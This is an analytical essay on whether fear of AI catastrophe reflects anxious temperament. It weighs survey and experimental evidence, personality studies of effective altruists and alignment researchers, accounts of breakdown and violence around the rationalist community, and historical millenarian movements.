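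In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, which covered 16 concerns about AI, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Twelve characteristics, including age, education, income, politics and religiosity, together explained 8 per cent of the variation in overall concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. The survey didn't measure personality, so temperament could explain some of the remaining variation, as could job prospects, news habits and careless answers.

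Women's greater concern also complicates the personality results. Coelho's female participants feared the singularity more than the men did, and women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism. If women are more concerned about AI for some other reason, such as their jobs or the use of deepfakes against them, a survey will show a link between neuroticism and fear of AI even if neuroticism doesn't influence that fear. Researchers can reduce this problem by analyzing women and men separately.

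### A survey in which 96 per cent feared death

The most dramatic figure in this literature comes from a survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96 per cent feared death in the context of rapid advances in AI, 92.7 per cent felt anxious about meaninglessness, and 87.7 per cent felt guilt over potential AI catastrophes. If those figures were right, almost everyone would be afraid, so personality could make little difference.

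The questionnaire can't support such claims. It is a standard 13-item measure of existential anxiety, in which participants answer yes or no to statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". As the paper prints them, none of the items mentions AI. One of the two items behind the guilt figure is "I often feel anxious because of feelings of guilt", which doesn't mention catastrophes.

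The researchers say they put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before every item. This makes some items odd, such as one stating that, in terms of recent AI development, one knows life has meaning. Participants could easily have ignored the prefix and answered about death in general. The researchers could have checked for this by giving a randomly chosen half of the sample the same items without the prefix. If, for example, 88 per cent of that half had reported anxiety about death, compared with 90 per cent of the other half, the mention of AI would have added about two percentage points.

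Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Alkhalifah and colleagues counted 288 participants as afraid of death because of such developments, so their count must include at least 131 people who said they were unaware of them.

The 96 per cent is also larger than the share who gave an anxious answer to either item about death alone. 90.3 per cent said they often thought about death and felt anxious, and 61.7 per cent rejected a statement that they were prepared for death and therefore not anxious about it. The researchers seem to have counted anyone who gave at least one anxious answer. If so, 103 people said both that they often thought about death and felt anxious and that they were not anxious about it.

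Stranger still, the paper's table shows that 82.3 per cent answered no to "I know life has meaning", which would be surprising anywhere and especially in a country as religious as Saudi Arabia. The "yes" and "no" columns may be the wrong way round. If we swap them, 82 per cent know that life has meaning, 83 per cent are resigned to fate, and fewer than 10 per cent often feel anxious about death. The 103 contradictory pairs of answers also disappear. Only the raw data could confirm this guess.

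Even with the columns in the right order, the survey couldn't show whether anxious people are more afraid of AI. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder, so they left out many of the people the selection claim is about. They also didn't ask participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

### What a small correlation would mean

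A hypothetical group of 10,000 adults can show how much a weak link between anxiety and belief would matter. In this example, anxiety and strength of conviction about AI both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them is 0.2, and the most convinced tenth, or 1,000 people, hold the AI-doom view. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

With no correlation, 100 of the 1,000 most anxious people would hold the view. With a correlation of 0.2, about 172 of them do, compared with about 48 of the 1,000 calmest. The most anxious tenth are therefore more than three times as likely as the calmest tenth to hold the view, but 83 per cent of them don't. About 361 of the 1,000 people who hold the view are less anxious than the median adult.

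| Correlation between anxiety and conviction | Most anxious tenth who hold the view | Calmest tenth who hold the view | Holders who are calmer than the median adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 7% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 5% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 3% | 29% |

In this population, the AI-doom view is much more common among very anxious people than among very calm ones. But the average holder is at about the 64th percentile of anxiety, so we learn little about a person's anxiety from hearing that she expects an AI catastrophe. The correlation may arise because the view attracts anxious people slightly more than others, but even then it would be unreasonable to dismiss any particular believer as anxious.

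The surveys may understate the true correlation, because short questionnaires measure people imprecisely and this makes links between traits and opinions look weaker. Among the 351 English speakers, the correlation between sadness and negative attitudes toward AI rises from 0.19 to about 0.27 after a standard correction for the reliability of the two scales. But the attitudes scale combines fear, extinction and job losses, so the correlation with belief in extinction alone could be larger or smaller.

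The gap also grows as the group becomes more extreme. If we count only the most convinced 1 per cent as believers and keep the correlation at 0.2, the average believer is at about the 70th percentile of anxiety, which is noticeably above average but far from an illness. A typical survey of 400 people would include about four such believers, too few to draw any conclusions about them.

Nor does the table show whether selection, effect or a third factor such as pessimism produced the correlation.

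### What reading about extinction does

Experiments can show whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people more afraid, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three such experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

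The headlines about existential threats increased people's fears of such scenarios. Random assignment should have put similar shares of anxious people in every group, so temperament can't explain the difference. This is better evidence for the effect claim than any of the surveys provide for the selection claim. But it supports only a limited version of the effect claim, because being more concerned after reading a headline is different from sleeping badly or being unable to work. The concern may also fade within hours.

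Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms that AI already does, and they found that it doesn't. Even participants who had read the apocalyptic headlines worried more about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about a future catastrophe. That result is hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that the public is hysterical about extinction.

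The same kind of experiment could test selection. Researchers would measure neuroticism, then have each participant read either an argument for AI catastrophe or an unrelated article, and ask for the probability of catastrophe before and after. If the argument raised the average probability from 5 to 15 per cent among neurotic participants but only from 5 to 8 per cent among calm ones, that would be good evidence that anxious people are more easily persuaded. If both groups moved to 10 per cent, critics would have to look for selection elsewhere, perhaps in who seeks out such arguments.

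UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which participants read that experts expected machines to replace human workers in many professions. Different groups were given different dates, and only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. The researchers suggested that it may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If people simply caught fear from frightening text, as Andreessen's talk of social contagion implies, the nearest date should have worried them most. However, losing a job is very different from extinction, and a worker in her fifties may care less about 2060 however credible the forecast is.

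### Reports from therapists

Psychotherapists see more serious distress than experiments with headlines can produce. According to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that fears about AI have become a regular part of her working day, including among clients outside the technology industry. In her career she has "never seen an existential threat like this". The Week adds that people already diagnosed with a disorder, such as generalized anxiety disorder, may feel distress about AI even more intensely.

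That last observation fits the idea that anxious people react more strongly to the same news, but it is weak evidence about what they believe. People with generalized anxiety disorder would worry more about AI because they worry more about most things. They may feel worse about a catastrophe without thinking it more likely than other people do. Therapists also seldom meet people who accept the same argument calmly and don't need treatment.

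Much of the anxiety about AI that therapists call existential has little to do with extinction. The Argentine news site Infobae, drawing on The Washington Post, reports that Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco area, felt what she described as a form of existential terror when she realised that someone could use AI to copy her face and voice so well that even she might believe the video. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said that people who lose their jobs to AI may lose their sense of purpose as well as their income. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, said most distress about AI concerns more immediate things than a superintelligence. The psychologist Yuxin Sun told The New York Times that the dread some people express often comes from a sense of having lost control and meaning, which is close to existential anxiety.

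*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the psychiatric literature, treats anxiety about AI as a source of stress that can worsen existing vulnerabilities and symptoms, rather than as a separate diagnosis. Jo divides this anxiety into five overlapping kinds, which concern keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, being watched or controlled, the boundary between humans and machines, and the survival of humanity. Jo suggests that a habit of expecting the worst and a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce the fear about humanity's survival, which is the selection claim in clinical language. Jo also suggests that public debate, the media and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen this fear, which is closer to the effect claim.

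Jo acknowledges that there is little evidence that anxiety about AI causes psychiatric symptoms. In one of the few quantitative studies, which surveyed 217 Romanian adults, stress about AI and other technology accounted for 11.7 per cent of the variation in anxiety. The researchers used a general scale for stress from technology. They also surveyed people only once, so the study can't show whether the stress or the anxiety came first.

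Jo also advises clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. This is fairly easy when a patient won't leave the house because of sharks, but much harder when the patient fears that AI will kill everyone, because experts disagree about the danger and psychiatrists have no special knowledge of it. A clinician who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 could call a patient deluded, while one who thinks it is 1 in 10 could call the same patient sensible. Jo's other criteria are more useful here, because they concern sleep, work, withdrawal from other people, and whether the patient can still test the belief against reality.

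Therapists disagree somewhat about whether information helps. Wright advises people to try AI tools or take an introductory course so that the technology seems less vague and threatening. Justin Matthews told CBS News that people shouldn't research AI out of fear, though he encourages them to do so out of curiosity. Jo cites research in which people who understood AI better were less anxious about it, but Travis M.'s participants were about equally concerned regardless of how much they said they knew. Knowing how a chatbot works might well reassure someone who fears being unable to use one, but it is less likely to reassure someone who has read Hubinger's estimate, since that concern doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

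Clinics could test whether AI is making people ill or only giving them something new to talk about by counting all their anxious patients as well as the ones who mention AI. If AI is replacing other worries, the total should stay about the same while complaints about AI rise. A rising total would fit better with the claim that AI is making people ill, though the economy and waiting times for appointments could also change the total.

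### Growing public concern

Infobae reports that in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 American adults, 52 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021 the figure was 37 per cent. Neuroticism changes slowly in most adults, so personality differences can't explain most of the 15-point rise in five years.

A rough calculation shows that rising neuroticism is a very poor explanation for the increase in concern. Suppose that concern about AI follows a bell curve, that its correlation with neuroticism is 0.2, and that nothing else about people or AI changed between the two surveys. For the share of concerned people to rise from 37 to 52 per cent, the average American's neuroticism would have to increase by about 1.9 standard deviations. The average person in 2026 would then be more neurotic than about 97 per cent of people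 were in 2021. Nobody has reported an increase close to that size, so something else must have changed.

Concern about AI has many possible causes. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many people have used such systems, seen convincing fakes or worried about their jobs. News coverage has also grown, and some of it has been frightening. The Pew question doesn't separate these causes or mention extinction. People can also be concerned about AI and still want to use it. In Pew's 2025 survey, according to Infobae, about three quarters of Americans accepted help from AI with everyday tasks, while more than half rated its risks to society as high.

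The rise in concern does not rule out selection. In 2021 few people had heard a serious argument that AI might kill everyone, so anxious people had little chance to accept or reject it. A stable trait can affect who accepts an argument as it spreads. For example, 20 per cent of anxious people and 10 per cent of calm people might accept the argument when they hear it. If the share of each group that has heard it grows from one tenth to one half, the number of believers in both groups will grow fivefold without any change in personality. Anxious people will be twice as likely as calm people to believe it both before and after the increase.

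Older survey results may not describe the people who are worried now. Guingrich and Graziano's participants answered in June 2023, only months after most of them could have first tried a chatbot. Stein and colleagues found that younger people were more favourable to AI, but in the 2026 figures that CBS News cited, 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, slightly above Pew's figure for all adults. If the influence of age can change that quickly, the influence of neuroticism might have changed too. When few people fear something, those who do may be unusually anxious, but as the fear spreads, the people who share it should become more like the general population.

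Researchers could check this by following the same people for several years. They would measure neuroticism at the start, then ask participants each year how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether they had come across the argument since the last survey. Coxon's resignation would have made a good natural test, because millions of people heard about the danger within a few days. Researchers who had measured neuroticism in a panel in August 2026 could have checked by October whether its more anxious members were more likely to believe him.

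## Are people who work on AI risk more anxious than others?

Few people have arranged their lives around the danger of AI, so we can learn little about those who have from surveys of the public. Two surveys have measured personality in or near the AI safety community, and their results conflict. In the 2018 survey, men in effective altruism scored as calmer than other men their age. In the 2024 survey, both effective altruists and AI alignment researchers scored as more neurotic than the general population. The 2018 survey deserves more weight because it had a much better comparison group, but it covered effective altruists in general, many of whom worked on poverty or animal welfare.

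### Two surveys that disagree

The 2018 edition of the effective altruism community's annual survey included optional personality questions, and about 1,500 people answered those on neuroticism. They rated how well two pairs of adjectives described them: "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable". Their average neuroticism was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Neuroticism varies with age and sex, so the analysts compared respondents with published norms for people of the same age and sex. Men aged 21 to 30 scored about 0.39 standard deviations below the norm, and men aged 31 to 40 about 0.37 below it. The average man in the younger group was therefore at about the 35th percentile for his age. The analysts reported no clear difference for women.

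The confidence interval printed for the younger men seems to contain an error. The analysts estimated the difference at 0.388, with an interval from 0.255 to 0.421. An interval of this kind should extend about equally far on both sides of the estimate, as the one for the older men does (0.231 to 0.500 around 0.366), but this one extends 0.133 below and only 0.033 above. The analysts probably meant to write 0.521 instead of 0.421, which would put 0.388 exactly in the middle. With either number, the whole interval is well above zero.

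AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reported the opposite result. The company, which does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Both groups scored significantly higher than its general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. AE Studio is sympathetic to the work, but it also suggested a version of the selection claim, that a heightened sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to the field.

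| | 2018 community survey | AE Studio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | About 1,500 effective altruists | About 125 alignment researchers, most of them with funding for their work, and 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause |
| How they came to answer | Optional questions in a long annual survey | Forum posts, with a $40 donation to a good cause for each eligible respondent |
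| Comparison group | Published norms for the same age and sex | The sample in the paper that validated the questionnaire |
| Neuroticism | Lower than the norm among men | Higher than the comparison sample in both groups |

The comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, took their general-population figures directly from the validation paper. The 2018 survey's analysts noticed that the participants in that paper all seem to have been Brazilian. People in different countries can answer the same personality questions differently, so AE Studio may have measured a difference between Brazilians and readers of English-language forums. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. With 125 researchers, the margin of error on their average is already only about 0.18 standard deviations.

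AE Studio's other results are another reason for doubt, because its effective altruists scored higher than the comparison sample on all five traits. This is odd, since neurotic people tend to be less extraverted and less conscientious than others. It would make more sense if AE Studio's respondents were readier to agree with statements about themselves, or if the comparison sample was unusual. A member of AE Studio's team later noted that agreeing with any of its agreeableness questions raised the score, so a habit of agreeing could have raised the scores on at least that trait.

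However, adjusting for sex would probably widen the gap AE Studio found between alignment researchers and their comparison sample, which scored lower on neuroticism. Berg and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the researchers were men. If women average 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism, an otherwise typical group with that many men should score about 0.14 standard deviations below a population that is half female. Adjusting for age would probably narrow the gap, since most of the researchers were under 30 and young adults tend to be somewhat more neurotic than older ones.

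Both surveys also depended on volunteers. One reader told AE Studio that he had abandoned its questionnaire because it was long and included questions he didn't want to answer. He expected the people who finished it to be more junior and less busy than the typical researcher. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. Its respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The survey therefore reached real researchers, but anxious researchers may still have been more willing than calm ones to take 15 minutes to describe their feelings. In 2018, respondents had to continue into an optional section, which might have favoured patient, calm and conscientious people.

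An analysis of the 2018 survey tested whether AE Studio's focus on active members explained the difference. It looked at about 250 respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week for the movement. They were, if anything, slightly less neurotic than the whole 2018 sample, and less neurotic than AE Studio's respondents. So active involvement doesn't seem to explain the difference. However, the two questionnaires were different, and people who overstate their hours may also overstate how calm they are.

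In the six years between the surveys, ChatGPT came out and many people in the field began to expect powerful AI sooner. If the belief makes people anxious, alignment researchers could have become more anxious by 2024. The analysts doubted that the community's personality had changed much, because its mix of ages and sexes had barely changed and personality is fairly stable. They can't check this, because later editions of the survey dropped the personality questions to save space. Their best evidence about temperament therefore dates from a time when fear of AI was a much less common reason to join.

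### People who leave

Even a perfect survey of current members would miss people who joined and left. A commenter on the 2018 results pointed out that some features of the movement might drive anxious people away, such as jobs that depend on short grants and a willingness to back projects that will probably fail. He compared its members to air traffic controllers. The work is very stressful, but people prone to anxiety may avoid it or fail the psychological tests for it, so controllers may be calmer than average by temperament.

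Suppose a quarter of the public is anxious, and so are 300 of the 1,000 newcomers to AI safety work. Half of the anxious newcomers leave within two years, compared with a fifth of the others. The 710 who stay include 150 anxious people, or 21 per cent. A researcher who surveyed them would find the field calmer than the public, even though its ideas had attracted more than the usual share of anxious people. The finding that male effective altruists are calm is therefore evidence that the movement isn't full of anxious men, but it doesn't refute the claim that anxious people are drawn to it.

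### Personality and priorities within the movement

The 2018 survey also asked respondents how much priority various causes should get, so analysts could check whether the more anxious members favoured work on AI. They averaged each person's ratings of AI, pandemics, nuclear security and other existential risks, then subtracted the person's average rating for global poverty and mental health. A high score meant that the person prioritised the long-term future.

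Personality predicted this score only weakly. People who reported less perspective taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, gave slightly more priority to the long-term future. The analysts emphasised this link, which held after adjustment for age, sex and the number of tests. Neuroticism had no reliable link with the score, which is some evidence against the idea that anxiety leads people to worry about AI in particular. The members who cared most about AI were probably about as calm as the rest.

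There are three reasons for caution. The score combines AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a person can prioritise AI because she thinks extra money would achieve a lot there, even if she puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent. The neuroticism measure had only two items, and the analysts had found that questionnaires that short often give unreliable scores. They added that people who have already joined effective altruism may be too similar for such links to show.

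A student used the same data to compare, for each of 11 causes, people who called it the top priority with people who would give it nothing. With five traits, that made 55 comparisons, of which 10 were significant at the usual level. Two of the differences the student described were in emotional stability. People who put animal welfare first were less emotionally stable than those who would give it nothing, and emotional stability also differed between the two groups for efforts to make society more rational. The student had predicted that people open to new experiences would favour AI safety, but the data did not support this. None of these results is firm, because the groups at the two extremes were small and the smallest p-value was 0.009, whereas a strict correction for 55 tests would require one below 0.001.

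AE Studio did something similar with its alignment researchers, training a simple statistical model on their personality, moral values and other traits. The model predicted their opinions about the field better than chance. More than 60 per cent of them supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the most useful predictor of that support was a political value, how much they valued liberty, rather than any measure of anxiety.

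AE Studio also asked the researchers how optimistic they were about life in general, including whether they had a "glass-half-full" mentality. Leaders of alignment organisations, who made up 18 per cent of the sample (about 22 people), included a cluster of extreme optimists. A cheerful temperament evidently doesn't stop someone from spending a career trying to prevent catastrophe, and it may help people found organisations that will probably fail. The researchers as a whole did not think their field was on track to solve its central problem. Because their forecasts and moods are separate, critics can go wrong when they infer one from the other.

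### Accounts of breakdown

Averages can hide a minority who suffer badly. The best-known account is Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected group, ran workshops teaching reasoning and self-improvement techniques. In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she barely moved for fear of harming people. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was depressed for months afterwards.

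Taylor mostly blames the conditions around her. In 2017, leaders at MIRI and CFAR came to think that human-level AI might arrive soon, and MIRI became secretive, telling researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing her own estimate of when AI would arrive, saying that discussing it might speed up AI and so endanger the world. She suggests it is unsurprising that, after a year of being told that a blog post could destroy everything, she came to think that her thoughts could too. Most of her friends belonged to the same community, and they spent much of their time together "debugging", or analysing and correcting each other's minds. Colleagues also told each other that very few people were really trying to save the world, which made each person's failings seem enormous.

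In this account the belief played a role, since her delusions included its theme that a small mistake could end the world. But Taylor did not think powerful AI was close, and she was under pressure partly because she disagreed, so conviction that doom was near can't be the whole explanation. Her disposition may also have mattered. She had been taking psychedelics to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once, and she suspects that MIRI would not have hired her if she had been more inclined to trust her own judgement over an organisation's. If she is right, the group selected people who were easy to influence, which is different from selecting anxious people.

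The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offered a rival explanation in a comment on Taylor's post. He blamed a circle of dissidents who saw ordinary society, including MIRI and CFAR, as hopelessly corrupt. He said they encouraged people to break free through drugs and painful conversations, took the resulting paranoia as progress, and discouraged treatment. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Another commenter, who knew the circle well, denied that any organised group existed. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards*, noting that her first post fell from above 200 points to 61 after Alexander's comment, which gained 382. The votes show which explanation readers preferred, but readers had little evidence beyond what the two writers gave them. Both writers blame the pressure of a close group and disagree mainly about which group it was.

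A CFAR organiser gave some evidence about disposition, describing two workshop participants who had psychotic episodes and had probably had milder ones before they came. One of the earlier episodes followed life stresses, and the other followed reading the Sequences, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky that brought the rationalist community together. Cannabis seemed to have set off the later of the two workshop cases. The organiser also knew of one person who had signed up for a workshop but cancelled because of mania or psychosis, before CFAR could have had any effect. Three people are too few to show how common such illness was among applicants, but these cases are consistent with vulnerable people being drawn to the workshops.

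A widely discussed LessWrong post gave a different account. Its writer had spent 2015 and 2016 in this social world and had come close to severe depression and suicide. He argued that people who are terrified of AI are covering up an older pain, and that the fear gives them a thrilling sense that everything they do matters, until they collapse. This combines the selection claim with the comfort claim, since people bring their pain with them and the drama distracts them from it. He insisted that the danger might still be real, but advised dealing with the pain first, because a racing heart doesn't help with a problem that won't be settled in the next few minutes.

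The post needed data on how common the pattern is, because readers' accounts conflicted. Some recognised themselves completely, including one who now felt better but still thought that AI might kill everyone. Others held the same belief but said they had never felt anything of the kind. One objected that the argument treats disagreement as a symptom, so it would work equally well against any cause that people care about. Another proposed a list of a dozen signs of the pattern, so that people could report which ones applied to them. The writer later returned to the theme in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, where he passed on a friend's comparison of the talk about AI to a Shepard tone, an auditory illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher. He guessed that in 2028 people would admit that powerful AI was taking longer than expected but still say that it was just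 around the corner.

CFAR's former head had watched a few hundred people come to take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and thought it often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion does. Some no longer felt entitled to rest, or agonised over whether to buy a cup of cocoa when the money could go towards saving the world. This is evidence that the belief can make people anxious, because she describes them changing as they took it up. It also suggests that their distress came from a sense of unlimited duty as well as from fear of dying, so someone who accepted the same forecast without feeling that duty might have been less distressed. But these are one person's recollections of people she met through her work, and those who stayed calm about the idea had less reason to talk to her about it.

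### Cases without a denominator

Besides her own psychiatric hospitalisation, Taylor knew of at least three others in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR, and of one person who became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and stole the worker's car. That makes at least five serious episodes, most or all of them within about three years. We can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many people could have had such an episode.

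If 5 in every 10,000 young adults have an episode this serious each year, we would expect about 4.5 cases over three years in a community of 3,000, and Taylor's five would be unremarkable. In a community of 300, we would expect about 0.45, and five would be roughly eleven times the normal rate. Estimates of the wider rationalist scene in the San Francisco Bay Area run to several thousand people, but an "immediate social circle" suggests a few hundred at most. Taylor includes people who had attended workshops without working for either organisation, so the circle has no clear boundary. Someone who sets the boundary after hearing about the cases can easily draw it around them and make almost any rate look alarming.

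The count of cases is uncertain too. People in this community write publicly about their mental health and discuss one another's, so a member may hear about episodes among friends of friends that an engineer at an ordinary company wouldn't. One participant in the discussion saw more psychosis reported among rationalists than among computer science graduate students, but acknowledged that gossip might explain the difference. But people often hide psychotic episodes, and Taylor waited four years to publish her account. Drug use also complicates the comparison, because psychedelics and cannabis can trigger psychosis in vulnerable people whatever they think about AI.

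Records from training programmes could provide the denominator needed to calculate rates of mental illness. MATS, which trains new alignment researchers and has attracted hundreds of applicants, could measure applicants' neuroticism and record their psychiatric history when they apply, then follow those it accepts and those it narrowly rejects. The two groups should begin with similar temperaments and beliefs about AI. If the accepted applicants became ill more often over the next three years, something about working in the field would be the likely cause. If both groups became ill equally often, but more often than graduate students of the same age who had never thought of applying, the applicants' disposition or their beliefs about AI would probably be the cause.

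### Small groups and violence

Ozy Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, estimates that the rationalist community has hosted "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which thought they were dealing with demons. Brennan belongs to the community, so is well placed to find such groups there, but is less likely to hear about similar groups among, say, yoga teachers. Taylor thinks San Francisco's start-up culture regularly produces cult-like companies, which is a reason to compare rationalists with other ambitious young people in the city before blaming these groups on beliefs about AI.

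Brennan's explanation, in a passage that Ground News excerpted, is that groups tend to work well when they write software, publish papers or otherwise deal with the outside world, and badly when they spend very long hours discussing psychology and their own relationships. If this is right, a group that fears AI and tests language models should be healthier than one that shares the fear but analyses its members' motives. The explanation fits Taylor's complaint about debugging. But it is an insider's impression, and cause and effect could be reversed, because a group that is already falling apart will spend more time talking about itself.

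The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan, anarchist transhumanists who gathered around a blogger known as Ziz. Ingram writes in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?* that they came to regard CFAR as corrupt, and that CFAR expelled them as dangerous. The journalist Max Read describes the group as implicated in at least six murders since 2022, while The Browser's *Rationalist Life* links it to six violent deaths. "Violent deaths" is the safer phrase because one of the dead was a member of the group. Ian Leslie reports that this member and a Border Patrol agent died in a gun battle in Vermont, and that another member's parents were found shot dead at home in Pennsylvania.

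The victims in Vermont and Pennsylvania were a border agent and a member's parents, none of whom were building AI, so the killings don't appear to be part of a campaign against it. Belief in a coming AI catastrophe may have helped bring the group together and convince its members that enormous things depended on them. But many people hold that belief, and most rationalists were appalled by the killings. Isolation, hostility to outsiders and a charismatic figure seem to have contributed more to the violence. Disposition may also have played a part. Taylor thinks the group attracted people with unusually severe consciences and did nothing to relieve them. The six deaths came from one small network whose members influenced one another, so in estimating the rate of violence among rationalists, they are closer to one event than to six separate ones.

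Fear of AI played a much more direct part in the attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home before dawn. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that the suspect had written about his fear of human extinction, cited Yudkowsky as an influence and mused in an online chat about violence against technology leaders. He had no criminal record, and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness.

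If the allegations are true, the belief probably explains why the attacker chose Altman, but it is much less clear that it explains why he attacked anyone. Thousands of people with the same fear have responded by doing research, lobbying politicians or, like Coxon, giving up a job. Mental illness might account for the difference, although his family and lawyer have an obvious interest in emphasising it, and most people with a mental illness are never violent. The online server where he talked about violence may have encouraged him or merely given him somewhere to talk. Members of the wider AI safety community overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction".

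Andreessen drew a different conclusion on the day of the attack. He wrote on X that the preachers of an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and he added a photograph of Charles Manson. Manson directed his followers to kill, and nothing in the reported evidence suggests that anyone in the AI safety community directed the attacker. A weaker version of the complaint is more plausible. If a writer tells a very large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone, one unstable reader may decide to stop them by force, even if the writer always condemns violence. Warnings about abortion, climate change or war carry the same risk. That is a reason to word such warnings carefully, but it doesn't show that their audience is more unstable than any other.

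Some of the strain that insiders describe can be explained without illness or a cult. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties in the Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, because some work at AI companies and others think those companies should stop. A person of ordinary temperament might find that upsetting, and would be just as worried whether or not the guests who frightened her were right.

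## Who joined millenarian movements, and why did they stay?

Converts to millenarian movements seem to have been unhappier than their peers before they joined. But most people who came into contact with a movement walked away, and personal ties strongly influenced who joined. These findings come from later researchers, who interviewed converts and also counted the people who turned the movements down. They only partly support the idea that such movements attract the poor, the desperate or the mentally unstable. Early scholars largely held that view, and people who call a belief a doomsday cult usually assume it.

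### Explanations from hardship

Unlike terror management theory, which starts from a universal fear of death, older explanations of these movements start from people's circumstances. The classic one is in the historian Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), about religious sects and uprisings in northern Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. He thought that the settled poor seldom joined them, because a peasant had a village, relatives and a lord with customary duties towards him. The recruits were people who had lost these ties through population growth and the new cloth trade, such as landless labourers, beggars and journeymen without steady work. When plague or famine came, they had nobody to turn to. A prophet, often a renegade monk or priest, then told them that they were God's chosen people and would soon destroy the rich and the corrupt clergy.

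Cohn called millenarian belief a collective fantasy and compared it to paranoia, because believers thought themselves both uniquely important and surrounded by demonic enemies. His most famous case is the German city of Münster, where radical Anabaptists took power in 1534. They drove out people who refused rebaptism, confiscated money, introduced polygamy and crowned a former tailor as king. The bishop's army retook the city the following year.

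Most of what we know about the people who joined these movements comes from chroniclers who hated them and had reason to describe them as a rabble. Better records don't always support that description. In the 1970s, Karl-Heinz Kirchhoff examined Münster's property records and found that the Anabaptists who came from the city were roughly as rich as their neighbours. Some of the most influential prophets of the Middle Ages, such as the abbot Joachim of Fiore, were learned men whom popes consulted. Cohn also had no believers to examine, so he inferred the paranoia from their doctrine. Even in his account, the trouble started with people's circumstances. A journeyman who had lost his trade and his village could find a prophet's promises appealing without having an unstable temperament.

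The theory of relative deprivation, which the anthropologist David Aberle applied to these movements in 1962, can more easily explain prosperous believers. He defined relative deprivation as a gap between what people legitimately expect and what they get. By this definition, a merchant who has lost half of a large fortune is deprived, but a farmer who has always been poor and expects nothing else is not. Aberle had good data on one case, the Navajo herders whom the US government forced to cut their flocks drastically in the 1930s. He found that those who had lost more livestock were more likely to take up the peyote religion, which uses a hallucinogenic cactus as a sacrament. Its members seek to change their own lives rather than the whole world, so the finding is only indirect evidence about millenarian movements.

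Almost everyone falls short of some expectation, however, so scholars who look for deprivation in a movement's history will nearly always find it. Aberle himself doubted that the theory could predict when or where a movement would appear. Jon Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, similarly suggests that people may join prophetic movements to resolve a mental conflict they already feel. His suggestion will have the same weakness until somebody measures that conflict before people join.

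In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), the political scientist Michael Barkun argued that a war, an epidemic or an economic collapse can destroy the familiar surroundings against which people test new ideas, leaving them unusually open to a prophet. One disaster is rarely enough, because help arrives from outside and people rebuild. Barkun thought a movement needed several disasters, existing ideas about the end of the world, a charismatic leader and a fairly isolated, uniform society, usually a rural one.

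These conditions help explain why most disasters produce no movement. But sociologists who study floods and earthquakes have mostly found survivors practical and helpful, not dazed and suggestible. Movements also appear without a disaster. Dorothy Martin, who led the most famous group in the psychological literature, was a housewife in a Chicago suburb in the prosperous 1950s, and her chief follower was a doctor at a university health centre.

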